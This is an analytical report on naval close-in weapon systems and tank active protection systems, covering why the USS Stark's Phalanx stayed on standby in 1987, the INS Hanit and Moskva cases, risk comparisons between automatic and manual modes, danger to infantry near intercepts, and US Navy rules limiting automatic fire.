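| 9:08 | The aircraft fires the second missile. The Stark radios two warnings, and a sailor goes on deck to arm the decoy launchers. |
| 9:09 | The lookout calls "missile inbound". The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later. |

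The Stark fired no weapons, and nobody gave an order to fire. The weapons console was unmanned until the last two minutes before the ship was hit. When an officer came to take it over, he had to ask the ship's second-in-command, who had come in about a routine matter, to get out of the chair.

The Stark's crew had four minutes from the moment the aircraft turned toward them, and the first missile took about 2 minutes and 20 seconds to arrive. Early press reports put the launch at 11 or 12 miles, which would have left little more than a minute, but that distance is roughly right only for the second missile. A joint American and Iraqi inquiry found that the pilot fired the missiles 70 seconds apart and that they hit 25 seconds apart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says*. At 300 meters a second, the second missile must therefore have started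 about 7 miles closer than the first.

### Why the Stark's gun stayed silent

Three days after the attack, Brindel told reporters that his crew normally kept the Phalanx in manual mode and was switching it to automatic when the first missile exploded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. But the investigation found that the gun was on standby throughout the attack and that nobody had switched it even to manual mode. Brindel was in his cabin until the first hit, so he could not have seen the settings himself.

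The standby setting also helps explain the lack of an alarm, which puzzled investigators in the first week. Unnamed officials in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said the gun should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode, but nobody had heard one. *Proceedings* complicates this explanation slightly by reporting that the gun's radar began to search for targets even on standby, though there is no sign that it detected the missiles.

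Brindel avoided automatic mode because the gun might shoot at low-flying friendly aircraft. An industry source replied that a crew can program the gun to respond only to objects moving at the speed of a rocket. That setting would have excluded most helicopters and slow patrol aircraft, but not fighters, which can fly as low and as fast as an Exocet.

Summers, an army colonel and writer on strategy, argued in *Stark Tragedy* (1987) that the captain, Brindel, would have been derelict to use automatic mode, because the rules he sailed under aimed to prevent diplomatic incidents and friendly aircraft were common in the area. Summers also estimated that Brindel had only about 60 seconds to respond. That estimate was reasonable a week after the attack, but the first missile's flight allowed more than twice as long.

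The danger to friendly aircraft is a good argument for manual mode with an operator at the panel, but not for standby with the operator out of the room. The argument also became much weaker at 9:05, when the aircraft that everyone was supposed to be watching turned toward the ship.

Accounts differed on whether the gun was broken. Unnamed Navy technicians claimed that the ship had left port needing a computer part for its Phalanx that was not available. A Pentagon official countered that the ship's daily readiness report mentioned no such problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. The investigation suggests that both were largely right. The gun had intermittently failed one of its operating tests, and a part that the crew believed to be defective was on order. Brindel knew this but chose not to report it, because his combat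 systems officer had told him that the gun would still work in "battle short", a setting that overrides the equipment's protective cut-outs.

The fault actually came from a badly connected wire in the gun's elevation circuitry. The crew had also not fired the gun since 22 March, so its calibration was overdue. They wrongly believed that they could fire it for practice only in an approved gunnery area. The wiring fault could have spoiled the gun's aim and made it miss even in automatic mode, but the gun never fired because nobody had switched it out of standby.

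The ship's course may have mattered as much as the setting, because switching the Phalanx to automatic without turning the ship might not have been enough. On frigates of the Stark's class, the Phalanx sits on the hangar roof near the stern, and its limited turning arc prevents it from firing within about 30 degrees of the bow. The missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, almost exactly on the edge of this blind zone. Turning the ship 30 degrees to the right would have put them well inside the gun's arc of fire, and a frigate can make that turn in under a minute. The Stark held the same course from when its radar detected the aircraft until the missiles hit.

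The lookout's last warning reached the bridge and a sailor with a telephone headset in the combat information center, but not the tactical action officer. It could have given him only seconds more to respond. The crew had already lost about two minutes by mistaking the missile launch for a surface contact.

The ship's SLQ-32, a receiver that detects the radars of approaching missiles, should also have warned the crew. *Proceedings* reports that its operator had turned off the audible alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him from other work. His reason was similar to Brindel's. A device that reacts to harmless things is a nuisance when there is no attack, so people silence it and don't notice the lost protection until an attack comes.

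### Could the Stark have defended itself?

Sharp concluded that the ship could have defended itself without taking the first hit if the crew had used the combat system properly, according to the passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The combat system includes anti-aircraft missiles, a 76-millimeter gun and decoys as well as Phalanx, so Sharp did not conclude that Phalanx would have shot down both Exocets, which nobody could have established.

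Phalanx would have had time to fire at both missiles. The version aboard the Stark fired 50 rounds a second, so five seconds of effective fire at each missile would have used about 500 of its 980 rounds. The missiles came 25 seconds apart, so the gun could have finished with one before turning to the other. Stopping just one would not have saved everybody. Investigators judged that the first missile did more damage than the second, even though its warhead failed to explode, because it carried burning propellant deeper into the ship.

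In a later letter to two defense newspapers, Brindel admitted deficiencies in the watch but wrote that the ship's radars and electronics "did not function as advertised", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. Besides the problem with the Phalanx's wiring, the device that automatically detects and tracks aircraft on the search radar was indeed out of order. But the crew tracked the attacking aircraft by hand throughout its approach, and better equipment would not have helped an officer who didn't believe that the pilot would attack.

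The destroyer USS Coontz had faced a similar approach three days earlier. When an Iraqi jet came within 39 miles, the crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship side-on so that the ship's weapons could aim at it, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The jet never turned toward the ship. One encounter isn't enough to establish that these steps deterred the pilot, but the Coontz would have been ready if he had attacked. *Proceedings* doesn't mention any automatic weapon in its account of the encounter.

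### INS Hanit

On 14 July 2006, during Israel's war with Hezbollah, a C-802 missile hit the stern of the warship Hanit about ten miles off the coast of Lebanon and killed four sailors. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2006), the ship carried a Phalanx, decoys, jammers and 64 Barak missiles for shooting down incoming missiles. The C-802 flew at about 300 meters a second and took only a minute to reach the ship from the shore.

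An Israeli military panel found that an officer had deactivated the Barak system about an hour before the attack without notifying the captain, The Jerusalem Post reported. The navy's explanation was that it did not know Hezbollah had such missiles, but military intelligence said it had passed on that information in 2003. On the morning of the attack, an officer acting on a "gut feeling" had also raised the possibility, but his superiors dismissed it as "imaginary and groundless".

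The crew also kept a radar fault from the captain. According to Greenberg's *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*, one of the central radars for identifying aircraft and missiles was malfunctioning, and the ship would not have left port if the crew had discovered this earlier. Experts quoted in a *Defense News* article reposted on StrategyPage thought the fault reduced only the radar's range, so the radar should still have detected a missile fired from less than ten miles away.

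The panel concluded that the crew should have been able to prevent the hit. The head of the navy, David Ben Bashat, disagreed. Two other Israeli ships had detected the missile but mistaken it for Israeli jets returning from Lebanon, so he believed the Hanit would have been hit even with every system working.

Ben Bashat's argument is strong against a defense that waits for a person's approval, because an operator who thinks he sees friendly jets won't approve the shot. A weapon in automatic mode would not have needed that approval and might have fired in time. But if experienced crews couldn't distinguish the missile from returning jets, automatic fire might have endangered real jets on other days. Ben Bashat also had an interest in concluding that his navy could not have prevented the deaths.

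It is confirmed that the Hanit's Barak missile defense was switched off, but not that its Phalanx CIWS was. *Defense News*, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship*, wrote that the officer had put "active defense systems" on standby. That could include the Phalanx, which the *Defense News* article on StrategyPage mentions alongside Barak. The Jerusalem Post names only Barak in its account of the panel's findings, and Greenberg writes of "some of the ship's defense systems" without naming any.

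### The Moskva and other possible cases

The Russian cruiser Moskva, flagship of the Black Sea Fleet, sank on 14 April 2022. Ukraine said two of its Neptune anti-ship missiles had hit the ship the day before, and American officials agreed. Russia's defense ministry blamed a fire that set off ammunition, and said the ship sank in rough seas while under tow. The Moskva carried six AK-630 guns and both short- and long-range anti-aircraft missiles, so many people have asked why none of them stopped the attack.

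Russia has not published a finding on why the Moskva's defenses failed. A leaked document, apparently a readiness report from shortly before the invasion of Ukraine, lists faults in the ship's weapons and radars, but Russia has never confirmed that it is genuine. Some analysts also inferred from photographs of the damaged ship that its fire-control radars were in their resting position, which would suggest that the crew never began to engage. Since two AK-630 mounts often share a radar, a single fault could have disabled two guns at once. Poor maintenance, late detection, a weapon left off and plain misses would all fit what is publicly known, so the Moskva is not a confirmed case of a crew having switched off its guns.

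There can be few other cases, because few warships with a CIWS have been hit by a missile. An Exocet missile hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield during the Falklands War in 1982, but the ship had no CIWS.

### Comparing the expected losses

A captain who avoids automatic mode accepts more risk from surprise attacks to reduce the risk to friendly aircraft. One way to compare these risks is to estimate the average number of deaths per day under each choice. The numbers here are illustrative, except for the 37 deaths on the Stark.

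Suppose that a surprise attack comes once in 1,000 days, that the gun in automatic mode stops half of these attacks, and that an attack that gets through kills 37 people. Automatic mode then saves an average of 37 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0185 lives a day. Suppose also that once in 10,000 days it shoots down a friendly aircraft, killing both people aboard. It then kills an average of 2 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0002 people a day, so it saves about 90 times as many people as it kills.

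The answer depends mostly on how often attacks come:

| Surprise attacks | Lives saved per day | Lives lost per day | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 days | 0.0185 | 0.0002 | Automatic |
| Once in 17,000 days | 0.0011 | 0.0002 | Automatic |
| Once in 92,500 days | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | Neither |
| Once in 1,000,000 days | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | Not automatic |

The rate of once in 17,000 days is a rough estimate for the Gulf. Summers put the American force there at about seven small warships and noted that nobody had attacked one since the Iran-Iraq War began in 1980. If the force was always that size, its ships had spent a combined total of about 17,000 days there by the night of the attack.

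These figures compare automatic mode with a gun that can't fire. The case for automatic mode is much weaker if the alternative is manual mode with an alert operator. If manual mode stopped 40 percent of attacks, compared with 50 percent for automatic mode, and never hit a friendly aircraft, automatic mode would save only 3.7 lives per attack, and the break-even point would be one attack in 18,500 days. That is very close to the rough rate for the Gulf, so Brindel's stated policy of manual mode was defensible, although what his crew actually did was not.

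A captain can also change the setting as the danger changes. Suppose that one in 100 approaches like the Iraqi jet's turn toward the Stark is an attack, and that in another one in 100, a harmless jet with a single pilot flies so low and close that the gun shoots it down. Switching to automatic for those few minutes would prevent 0.185 deaths on average and cause 0.01. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to keep the gun in manual mode on quiet days and switch to automatic at the first serious warning. But this policy requires somebody at the panel and a crew that recognizes the warning, and it fails if an attack comes without one.

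### What the comparison leaves out

The comparison depends on the chance of an attack, which nobody can estimate well when attacks are rare. The day before the Stark was hit, the record contained no attacks in about 17,000 ship-days. At the 95 percent confidence level, that is consistent with any rate up to one attack in 5,700 ship-days, including rates far below the break-even point, so a captain who relied on the record alone could have justified either setting.

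Three days before the attack, however, Brindel received a message warning that Iraqi attack flights would probably continue in the central Gulf, and two days later he attended a briefing on them. The Israeli navy also had intelligence about the C-802 missile before the Hanit was hit. In both cases, officers underestimated the danger because they gave too little weight to warnings they had already received.

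The dangers to the ship and to friendly aircraft also tend to rise together. A war brings more missiles and more friendly jets, many of them flying low and fast on their way home. The Hanit was in far more danger than it would have been on a peacetime patrol, and so was any Israeli pilot who flew near a ship with an automatic gun.

The number of people at risk also varies. If an attack kills four people, as on the Hanit, rather than 37, as on the Stark, the break-even point in the original comparison moves from one attack in 92,500 days to one in 10,000. If a false engagement hits an airliner carrying 290 people rather than a two-person aircraft, one such engagement every 10,000 days would kill an average of 0.029 people a day, more than automatic mode would save even with an attack every 1,000 days. A CIWS is unlikely to hit an airliner, because airliners seldom fly low and fast within 2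 km of a warship. The Vincennes used long-range missiles when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people.

That disaster came fourteen months after the attack on the Stark, in the same waters. In his review of the case, included in the *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff named the "STARK tragedy" among the events that formed its local context. A navy that has just lost 37 sailors by waiting is likely to fire sooner next time, though it would be too simple to say that one event caused the other. The comparison misses this effect because it treats each day as independent.

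It also leaves out escalation. If the Stark had shot down an Iraqi jet that was not attacking, the United States would have killed a pilot from a country it was quietly supporting. Shooting down an Iranian aircraft by mistake could have started a war. Failing to shoot can also escalate a conflict. Iraq apologized promptly for the attack on the Stark, but the United States still increased its naval presence in the Gulf, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

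A captain may expect more blame for shooting down a friendly aircraft than for being unprepared for an attack that nobody expected. But the admiral who disciplined the Stark's officers reprimanded both Brindel and the tactical action officer, even though he acknowledged that the attack was unexpected and came from an unlikely source. Both officers left the Navy.

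## How dangerous is an active protection system to people near the vehicle?

Friendly soldiers on foot, called dismounted infantry, often walk within a few meters of a tank. When the tank's active protection system (APS) stops a grenade, it sends metal or blast without warning into the space where they may be standing, called the danger area. The size of this area depends mostly on the system's design. For soldiers right beside the hull, an interception is probably safer than the hit it prevents, but for people farther out it can be more dangerous. A tank commander therefore has a more common reason than a ship's captain to switch off an automatic defense.

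### What can hurt someone

The interceptor is the most obvious hazard. The Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts*, a 2016 briefing for the US Congress, quotes a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) analysis of interceptors then in development, which ranged from small shaped charges to 105-millimeter fragmenting warheads similar to artillery shells. CBO's concern was greater because interceptors have to launch without a person's approval. It found that the United States and Israel tended to choose interceptors that reduce the hazard but don't eliminate it.

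The incoming munition can be more dangerous than the interceptor. A Kornet missile carries almost five kilograms of explosive, according to Centrum.cz. If Trophy sets it off 15 meters from the tank, the blast and steel fragments spread in all directions. Trophy's American supplier claims that intercepted warheads usually don't explode, but one did in the system's first combat interception, near Gaza in 2011. The Israeli army said the missile blew up far from the tank, according to Levy's *Missile fired at IDF tank thwarted by new shield*.

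Even if an intercepted warhead doesn't explode, its pieces can hit people nearby. The *Collaborative Point Paper on Active Protection Systems* (2006), from the joint American and Canadian defense-industry body NATIBO, lists leftover shrapnel from interceptions among the things a vehicle's armor must still stop. Soldiers on foot don't have that armor. Unexploded warheads can also injure people who find them after the vehicle has left.

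Moving launchers and radar are smaller concerns. Trophy and Iron Fist swing their launchers toward the threat in a fraction of a second, which could injure someone climbing on the turret. Arena doesn't have this problem because its charges sit in fixed positions. The whole Arena-E system, the export version of Arena, draws at most one kilowatt. If its radar sent out all of that power evenly in every direction, a person 5 meters away would receive about 3 watts per square meter, below the usual international guideline of 10 for the public. This is only a rough check, because a beam held on one person would be stronger.

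Radar can also endanger people by revealing where the vehicle is, because artillery aimed at the radar could hit infantry nearby. According to Dean, Rheinmetall claims that an enemy can detect some competitors' APS radars from 21.5 km away, but can detect Rheinmetall's own StrikeShield from about 350 meters when using ordinary field equipment.

A false engagement exposes people nearby to the interceptor without protecting anyone, so it is the hardest case to justify to them. Leonardo DRS's *TROPHY* claims an "extremely low false alarm rate" but gives no number. The Russian catalogue entry *Arena-E Active Protection System* rules out accidental firing, which no manufacturer can guarantee.

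A system can also fire at a real munition without doing any good. The Russian RPG-30 launches a small decoy rocket just ahead of the main one to draw the interceptor. If this works, people near the tank face both the interceptor and the main rocket's explosion on the hull. CBO also asked what happens when several protected vehicles drive together. Without coordination, two tanks might fire at the same grenade and expose soldiers between them to both interceptors.

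### Danger areas by design

The table compares the designs. Only Arena-E has a published figure from an official or industry source.

| System | What it sends out | Published danger area |
|---|---|---|
| Drozd | Rockets that burst into fragments | 25 to 30 m, from a popular article |
| Arena-E | A directed spray of fragments from a charge thrown above and to the side of the tank | 20 to 30 m radius, from a Russian arms catalogue |
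| Trophy | A narrow cone of metal penetrators | At least 30 to 50 m, from a popular article |
| Iron Fist | Blast, with few heavy fragments | No distance found |
| Iron Curtain | Charges that fire up or down along the vehicle's side | No distance found |

Drozd has the worst reputation. Centrum.cz writes that its rockets reliably killed everything alive within thirty meters of the tank, but cites no test. The claim is probably too broad. Drozd fired only toward the front of the turret, so the danger would have been much greater there than behind the tank.

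According to Defense Update's *ARENA-E Active Protection System for AFV*, the system throws a charge above and to the side of the tank. The charge bursts over the munition and is designed to direct its fragments downward, so many of them should hit the ground instead of flying level across the battlefield. A danger zone with a radius of 30 meters still covers about 2,800 square meters, though the catalogue calls it "small". Arena-E can also fire again within 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, which leaves soldiers no time to take cover between interceptions.

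Trophy concentrates its metal much more, which makes the danger area smaller but far deadlier. Suppose a charge throws 1,000 fragments evenly in all directions, and a soldier 30 meters away presents half a square meter of target. On average 0.04 fragments hit him, so he has about a 4 percent chance of being hit. If the same fragments all go into a cone that spreads 10 degrees to either side of its center line, a soldier outside the cone is safe from them, but nearly six hit a soldier inside it on average.

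Trophy fires a cone of penetrators toward the munition, and so roughly toward the attacker. If the launcher is 2.5 meters above the ground and aims at a grenade 10 meters away and 1.5 meters up, penetrators that miss reach the ground about 25 meters from the tank. They can hit anyone in their path, and they may ricochet off pavement or walls.

An explosive charge launches Trophy's penetrators (Trevithick, 2023, *Merkava Tank's Trophy Protection System Showcased In Hamas Video*), so there is also a blast at the tank. Leonardo DRS describes the interception as "kinetic (non-explosive)", but that is true only of the penetrators themselves.

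The danger area of 30 to 50 meters given for Trophy is doubtful. Centrum.cz attributes the figure to US Army test reports and Israeli experience in Gaza, but DOT&E's public accounts of the 2017 to 2019 tests give no such distance. The article more plausibly attributes the large danger area mainly to the incoming warhead, which can explode in the open whatever the interceptor's design.

Iron Fist relies on blast, which weakens quickly with distance. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure generally grows with the cube root of the amount of explosive, so ten times as much explosive only about doubles that distance. A small blast interceptor with a light casing should therefore endanger fewer people than a fragmenting one, as long as it doesn't set off the incoming warhead. Elbit Systems' *Iron Fist* promises interception "without endangering the operators or harming the defending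 platforms", which covers the crew and the vehicle but not the infantry outside.

Iron Curtain intercepts threats so close to the vehicle that it sends little metal across the street. Dean says this reduces the risk to soldiers and civilians who might otherwise be in the line of fire. But a soldier leaning against the hull is right next to the interception, and if the warhead still explodes, it does so almost where it would have without an APS.

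### What the American tests measured

American officials doubted Trophy's safety long before they bought it. In 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service, the US Army expected a competing Raytheon system to cause less collateral damage, though that system never entered service. By 2016 Rafael was claiming that independent tests had proved that Trophy's risk to civilians and soldiers on foot was "minimal". Army officials replied that Trophy met only Israeli safety standards. According to Defense Daily's *Army Will Decide In Early 2017 Whether To Speed Active Protection System*, an unnamed industry official predicted that Trophy would fail the American safety review because its interceptor threatened soldiers on foot and the vehicle's occupants. The official may have worked for a competitor.

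Seven tests in the 2017 trials examined the fragment hazard to nearby soldiers. DOT&E reports that Trophy engaged live munitions in these tests, so in principle the testers could measure fragments from both the interceptor and the warhead. DOT&E did not publish the results, so the public doesn't know where the testers measured fragments, how many they found, or what they counted as an injury.

Even if none of the seven tests would have hurt anyone, the true chance of injury per interception could still be as high as 35 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Fragment counts give more information than a yes-or-no injury result, but they don't measure blast injuries. Rafael's influence over which events took place also limits the results, because an interception that goes badly may scatter debris differently from one that goes as planned.

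The Army had also postponed the urban tests, so the seven events don't show what happens when fragments hit a wall beside the infantry. Rafael provided "exclusion zones" for some of the trials. DOT&E doesn't explain whether these were areas people had to leave or directions from which the testers could not shoot. It warned the Army to consider the risk of collateral effects before sending Trophy to its units.

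The second phase included concrete walls, but DOT&E mentions them only as a test of Trophy's performance and does not report on injuries to people outside the tank. DOT&E's *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Package version 3 (SEPv3) Tank* (2021) concluded from the 2021 trials that the tank's armor could potentially protect the crew from interception debris, but this finding does not cover soldiers standing beside the tank. The classified reports of 2020 and 2023 may contain a danger area for infantry, but the public cannot check the manufacturer's word "minimal".

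### Compared with what?

A warhead that isn't intercepted explodes on the vehicle, near the same people. Army officials told the Congressional Research Service that the incoming munition might do much more collateral damage than the small interceptor. They also noted that reactive armor endangers nearby soldiers. Trophy replaced some of that armor on the Abrams, so it reduced that hazard while adding its own.

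Whether an interception makes a person safer depends on where that person is. Suppose one soldier stands beside the hull, 2 meters from where a grenade would hit, and another stands 10 meters out, 2 meters to the side of the grenade's path. If the grenade explodes on the hull, the first soldier is 2 meters from the explosion and the second is about 10. If Trophy sets it off 10 meters out, those distances are reversed. Because the density of fragments falls with the square of the distance, the interception cuts the first soldier's exposure to the warhead's fragments by a factor of about 25 and raises the second soldier's by the same factor.

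If the warhead doesn't explode, both are safer from it, and the interceptor becomes the main danger. The following chances of injury are invented to show how the risks combine, using the Israeli estimate of an 85 percent interception rate.

| | Soldier beside the hull | Soldier 10 m out, near the munition's path |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of injury if the munition hits the tank | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of injury if Trophy intercepts it | 10% | 20% |
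| Overall chance per attack without Trophy | 30% | 5% |
| Overall chance per attack with Trophy | 13% | 18% |

With these numbers, Trophy more than halves the risk to the soldier beside the hull and more than triples it for the other soldier. If each false engagement carried the same 10 percent risk, the soldier beside the hull would be worse off with Trophy only if false engagements outnumbered real attacks by more than about 1.7 to 1.

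The comparison also leaves out the crew, who gain the most. An army might reasonably accept some extra danger to one soldier outside in order to protect the three or four people in the tank, but it can't claim that the system makes everyone safer.

### How armies adapt

Infantry and tanks need each other most in towns. The crew sees poorly from inside the vehicle, so soldiers on foot look for attackers in windows and cellars, often using the hull as cover. Marine Corps Gazette's *Trophy Active Protective System* (2018) warned that this closeness puts infantry at risk and that the Marines might have to change their tactics. Lieutenant General John Murray of the US Army told Warrior Maven that anything that shoots off a vehicle and blows something up "is not good for the integrated dismounted/mounted operations".

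The simplest change is to keep infantry farther away. Centrum.cz describes soldiers spreading out or staying directly behind the hull instead of walking along its sides. In a town, they may not have room to move away. If a tank is in the middle of a street 30 meters wide, a danger area with a 30-meter radius covers the full width of the street for more than 25 meters in each direction. Soldiers who stay outside that area can no longer use the tank as cover, and they may not be able to stop somebody from running up to it. Trophy doesn't protect against explosives planted on the hull by hand, which Hamas has used against Israeli tanks.

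A commander can instead block the sector where the infantry are. Leonardo DRS advertises user-defined safety zones for friendly troops, and Centrum.cz says a commander can turn off one side of the system while a squad advances there. If attacks come equally from all directions, blocking a quarter of the circle cuts an 85 percent interception rate to about 64 percent. The real loss could be larger, because an attacker who sees infantry on the left may guess that the left side is open. Blocking a sector also doesn't protect the infantry there from a warhead that explodes in the next sector.

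Switching the system off removes the risk from the interceptor but brings back the risk from the munitions it would have stopped. The Congressional Research Service expected that armies might have to do this near infantry or civilians, and warned that opponents could exploit it. Trevithick also notes that Trophy may not be active when infantry are nearby. Close-range ambushes are often most likely around infantry or civilians, so a crew that always switches the system off near them could be unprotected when an ambush comes.

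Soft-kill defenses avoid part of this problem. According to Defense Daily, a US Army general told Congress in 2016 that electronic means could defeat up to 90 percent of guided anti-tank missiles without endangering soldiers on foot. But jamming doesn't stop unguided rocket-propelled grenades, which are common in street ambushes.

American training has been slow to address this danger. When the Army tested several systems under a law passed for fiscal year 2008, it found that the US military had no tactics for using them. A decade later, the mock battles at Fort Bliss still did not simulate casualties from Trophy, and DOT&E reported that the Army had no plans to develop equipment to do so. An infantryman could therefore stand in front of a launcher during training without learning that he would have been hit. The Army was working on other training aids and simulators, which might teach this.

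### The injury record

There seems to be no publicly documented case of Trophy injuring an Israeli soldier or a civilian, which is consistent with the manufacturer's claims. After the first interception in 2011, the army reported no injuries on the Israeli side. Levy writes that Palestinians claimed artillery fire in the area, not Trophy, hurt one person. Eyewitnesses disputed that there was an interception, saying that the grenade had hit the tank and set it on fire.

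The lack of reported injuries is some evidence that Trophy has not regularly killed soldiers walking beside tanks. If it had done so during its thousands of reported interceptions, the soldiers' comrades and families would probably have made this known.

It is much weaker evidence that such injuries are rare. If 1,000 interceptions had taken place with a soldier inside the danger area and none had caused an injury, the chance of injury per interception would very likely be below 0.3 percent. But nobody has published how often soldiers were that close, and crews may have switched Trophy off when they were. Fragments from an interceptor also arrive at almost the same moment as fragments from the enemy's warhead. Doctors treating a wound would have little reason to find out which one caused it, and might simply attribute it to the enemy attack in the medical record.

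### Bystanders in cities

Civilian injuries would be even harder to trace, because there may be no investigation of a death in a street where both sides were firing. Soldiers can learn to stay out of the danger area, but civilians don't know how large it is, whether the system is on, or which sectors the commander has blocked. The attack is also over too quickly to warn them.

The danger area also moves with the vehicle. If a tank has a danger area 30 meters in radius and drives at 20 km/h, a person standing close to its path is inside that area for about 11 seconds. Over one kilometer of street, the area sweeps across homes and shops on both sides, although walls will stop many of the fragments. If an attacker fires from a third floor, Trophy has to aim upward, and penetrators that miss the grenade may fly into the building it came from, where other people may live.

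Safety zones for friendly troops don't reliably protect bystanders. A commander can block the side where he knows a squad is walking, but he often can't know who is behind a wall. The radar measures the munition's path, and nothing in Leonardo DRS's description of Trophy suggests that the system checks for people beyond the target. The only reliable way to keep the interceptor from hitting bystanders is to turn the system off or keep the tank out of the street.

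The comparison with an unintercepted warhead still matters for civilians. If a missile is about to hit a tank parked outside a house, stopping it may well save the people in the house. But the comparison leaves out how the system may change where the tank goes. A commander who trusts Trophy may drive down a street he would otherwise avoid, and attackers may fire several rockets at once to overwhelm the system. The street's residents would then be in more danger, even if every interception made the immediate attack less harmful to them.

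## What limits do navies and armies set on automatic fire?

Most limits on an automatic weapon apply before it fires. Engineers review it before it enters service, and commanders decide when a crew may switch it to automatic. While it is running, firing cutouts and a hold fire command can stop a shot, and investigators can examine the records afterwards. The US Navy has released more of its rules than most forces have, but many of the released rules date from the 1990s.

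### Before the weapon enters service

An independent board, the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, reviews the safety of the US Navy's weapons. According to slides from NDIA, an American defense-industry association, the board has separate expert panels for software and for fuzes. Other NDIA slides list the events that trigger a review, including design milestones, tests, deployment, product improvements and accidents. Reviewing improvements matters for Phalanx because several upgrades changed the radar or the computer that determines when to fire.

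A weapon can pass a review with some risk remaining. Reviewers score each hazard from 1 to 20 by the severity and likelihood of an accident, and the program's own manager can accept the lowest-risk hazards, which score 18 to 20. Britain has a similar process. Its Defence Safety Authority's munitions regulations (DSA, 2026) provide for certification, a safety review panel and accident reporting.

Live tests can cover only a few situations. Kunstmann reports that the Navy's warfare center at Dahlgren uses a simulation to plan, conduct and evaluate live-fire tests of close-in weapon systems. A simulation can include situations too dangerous to stage, such as a friendly jet flying in front of a missile, but it can repeat its designers' mistakes. If the designers had assumed that the original Phalanx radar measured every helicopter's speed correctly, the simulation would not have shown one of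 the gun's known faults.

Testing also can't show that a very rare error is rare enough. Suppose the Navy wanted to be 95 percent sure that a gun in automatic mode would hit a friendly aircraft less than once in 10,000 days. Testers would need about 30,000 days without such an accident, or 82 years with a single mount, in conditions as crowded as those in a real operation. Commanders therefore have to limit when and where crews use the gun, even after it passes every test.

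### Who may switch the gun to automatic

The clearest public account of the Navy's rules is in the training slides for future captains in FAS's *Surface Officer Warfare School Documents*. The slides describe three "weapon postures", or levels of readiness, from a tactical note apparently written in 1994. FAS's *Weapon Systems Postures Purpose* traces the postures to "the Saratoga incident", presumably the October 1992 accident in which the carrier USS Saratoga fired two missiles at a Turkish destroyer during an exercise and killed five people.

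The table combines FAS's *Weapon Posture 3*, *Weapon Posture 2* and *Weapon Posture 1*. "Firing devices" are mechanical or electrical parts that the weapon cannot fire without.

| Posture | Where the firing devices are | Time needed to raise readiness | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | With the captain | Up to several hours | In home port and nearby American waters |
| 2 | With authorized crew members | Up to several minutes | On routine deployment |
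| 1 | In the weapon | Very little | For practice firing, or when a commander orders it |

In posture 1, the captain may let the ship's systems track and engage targets automatically. But according to the instructor's notes, no weapon can fire in any of the three postures until an operator takes a further step. These statements are hard to reconcile unless that step is switching the gun to automatic. FAS's *Ship Systems Configuration* recommends a fourth level, "tactical", for times of heightened readiness, and a Phalanx in automatic mode probably belongs there.

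The postures reduce accidental firing but weaken the ship's defense somewhat. FAS's *Weapon Postures & ROE* acknowledges that they may make it harder for a captain to defend the ship, although the right of self-defense still applies. The effect could be serious. If the postures had existed when USS Stark was attacked, and the ship had been in posture 2, its crew might have spent the four minutes after the Iraqi jet's turn installing the firing devices.

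A captain who sees a threat coming can raise the ship's readiness and inform his superiors. According to FAS's *Transition Between Weapon Postures*, no superior had ever overruled a captain who did this in a threatening situation. The slides also report more than 15 major weapons accidents or incidents since the postures took effect. That number covers weapons of every kind, and without dates or a count from earlier years, we can't tell whether the postures helped.

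Captains set more detailed rules in their battle orders. FAS's *Battle Orders* tells them to choose equipment modes, decide how much authority the tactical action officer has to release weapons, and plan responses to a sudden attack. An order could, for example, require someone to man the Phalanx panel and switch the gun to automatic if an unidentified jet turns toward the ship within 40 miles. On the Stark, such an order would have let the crew act on the jet's course instead of having to judge the pilot's intentions.

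Manual mode also appears in the training. A checklist in FAS's *Own Ship Considerations* includes whether the CIWS is in "remote manual", meaning manual mode run from the combat information center. The slide's label suggests it comes from a lesson on evacuating civilians, when friendly helicopters and boats would be close to the ship. The item is for the captain to consider and does not require manual mode.

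Outside checks on these choices are uneven. The training school and a training group review a captain's battle orders, but FAS's *Battle Orders Who Evaluates Them* notes that superiors have reviewed them only in some cases. Under *The Commanding Officer*, a chapter of the US Navy's regulations, a captain who delegates authority remains responsible for the safety of the whole command.

When several services defend the same area, an area air defense commander sets further limits. U.S. Air Force doctrine lists Phalanx among the weapons that lower commanders normally control, within limits that depend on the threat and the complexity of the engagements. One way to set these limits is the weapons control status, which has three levels. "Weapons free" lets crews fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly, "weapons tight" only at targets they have identified as hostile, and "weapons hold"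 only in self-defense or on a specific order.

A Phalanx in automatic mode fits "weapons free" best, because the gun never establishes that its target is hostile. Under "weapons tight", a captain could justify automatic mode as self-defense, but only by accepting that speed and heading are enough to identify an attack. The Stark's captain faced the same difficulty. He told the Los Angeles Times that Iraqi aircraft counted as friendly and that he could fire on one only if it showed hostile intent, which the gun can't judge.

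### Limits while the gun is running

*Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, an older training text, describes mechanisms that break a ship gun's firing circuit whenever the gun points where a shot would endanger the ship or its crew. The gun can still turn through that sector, so it can follow a target past the mast and resume firing on the other side. No judgment is needed during an attack, because the ship's structure is fixed relative to the gun.

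A fixed cutout can't protect another ship, because the ship moves. Seen side-on from 2 km away, a 200-meter ship fills nearly 6 degrees of the horizon, and if it crosses at 10 meters a second, it moves about 17 degrees in a minute. Someone would have to keep moving the blocked sector, or the gun's computer would need constant updates on the friendly ship's position. Either method could have protected USS Iwo Jima and USS Missouri, but only if the position was correct.

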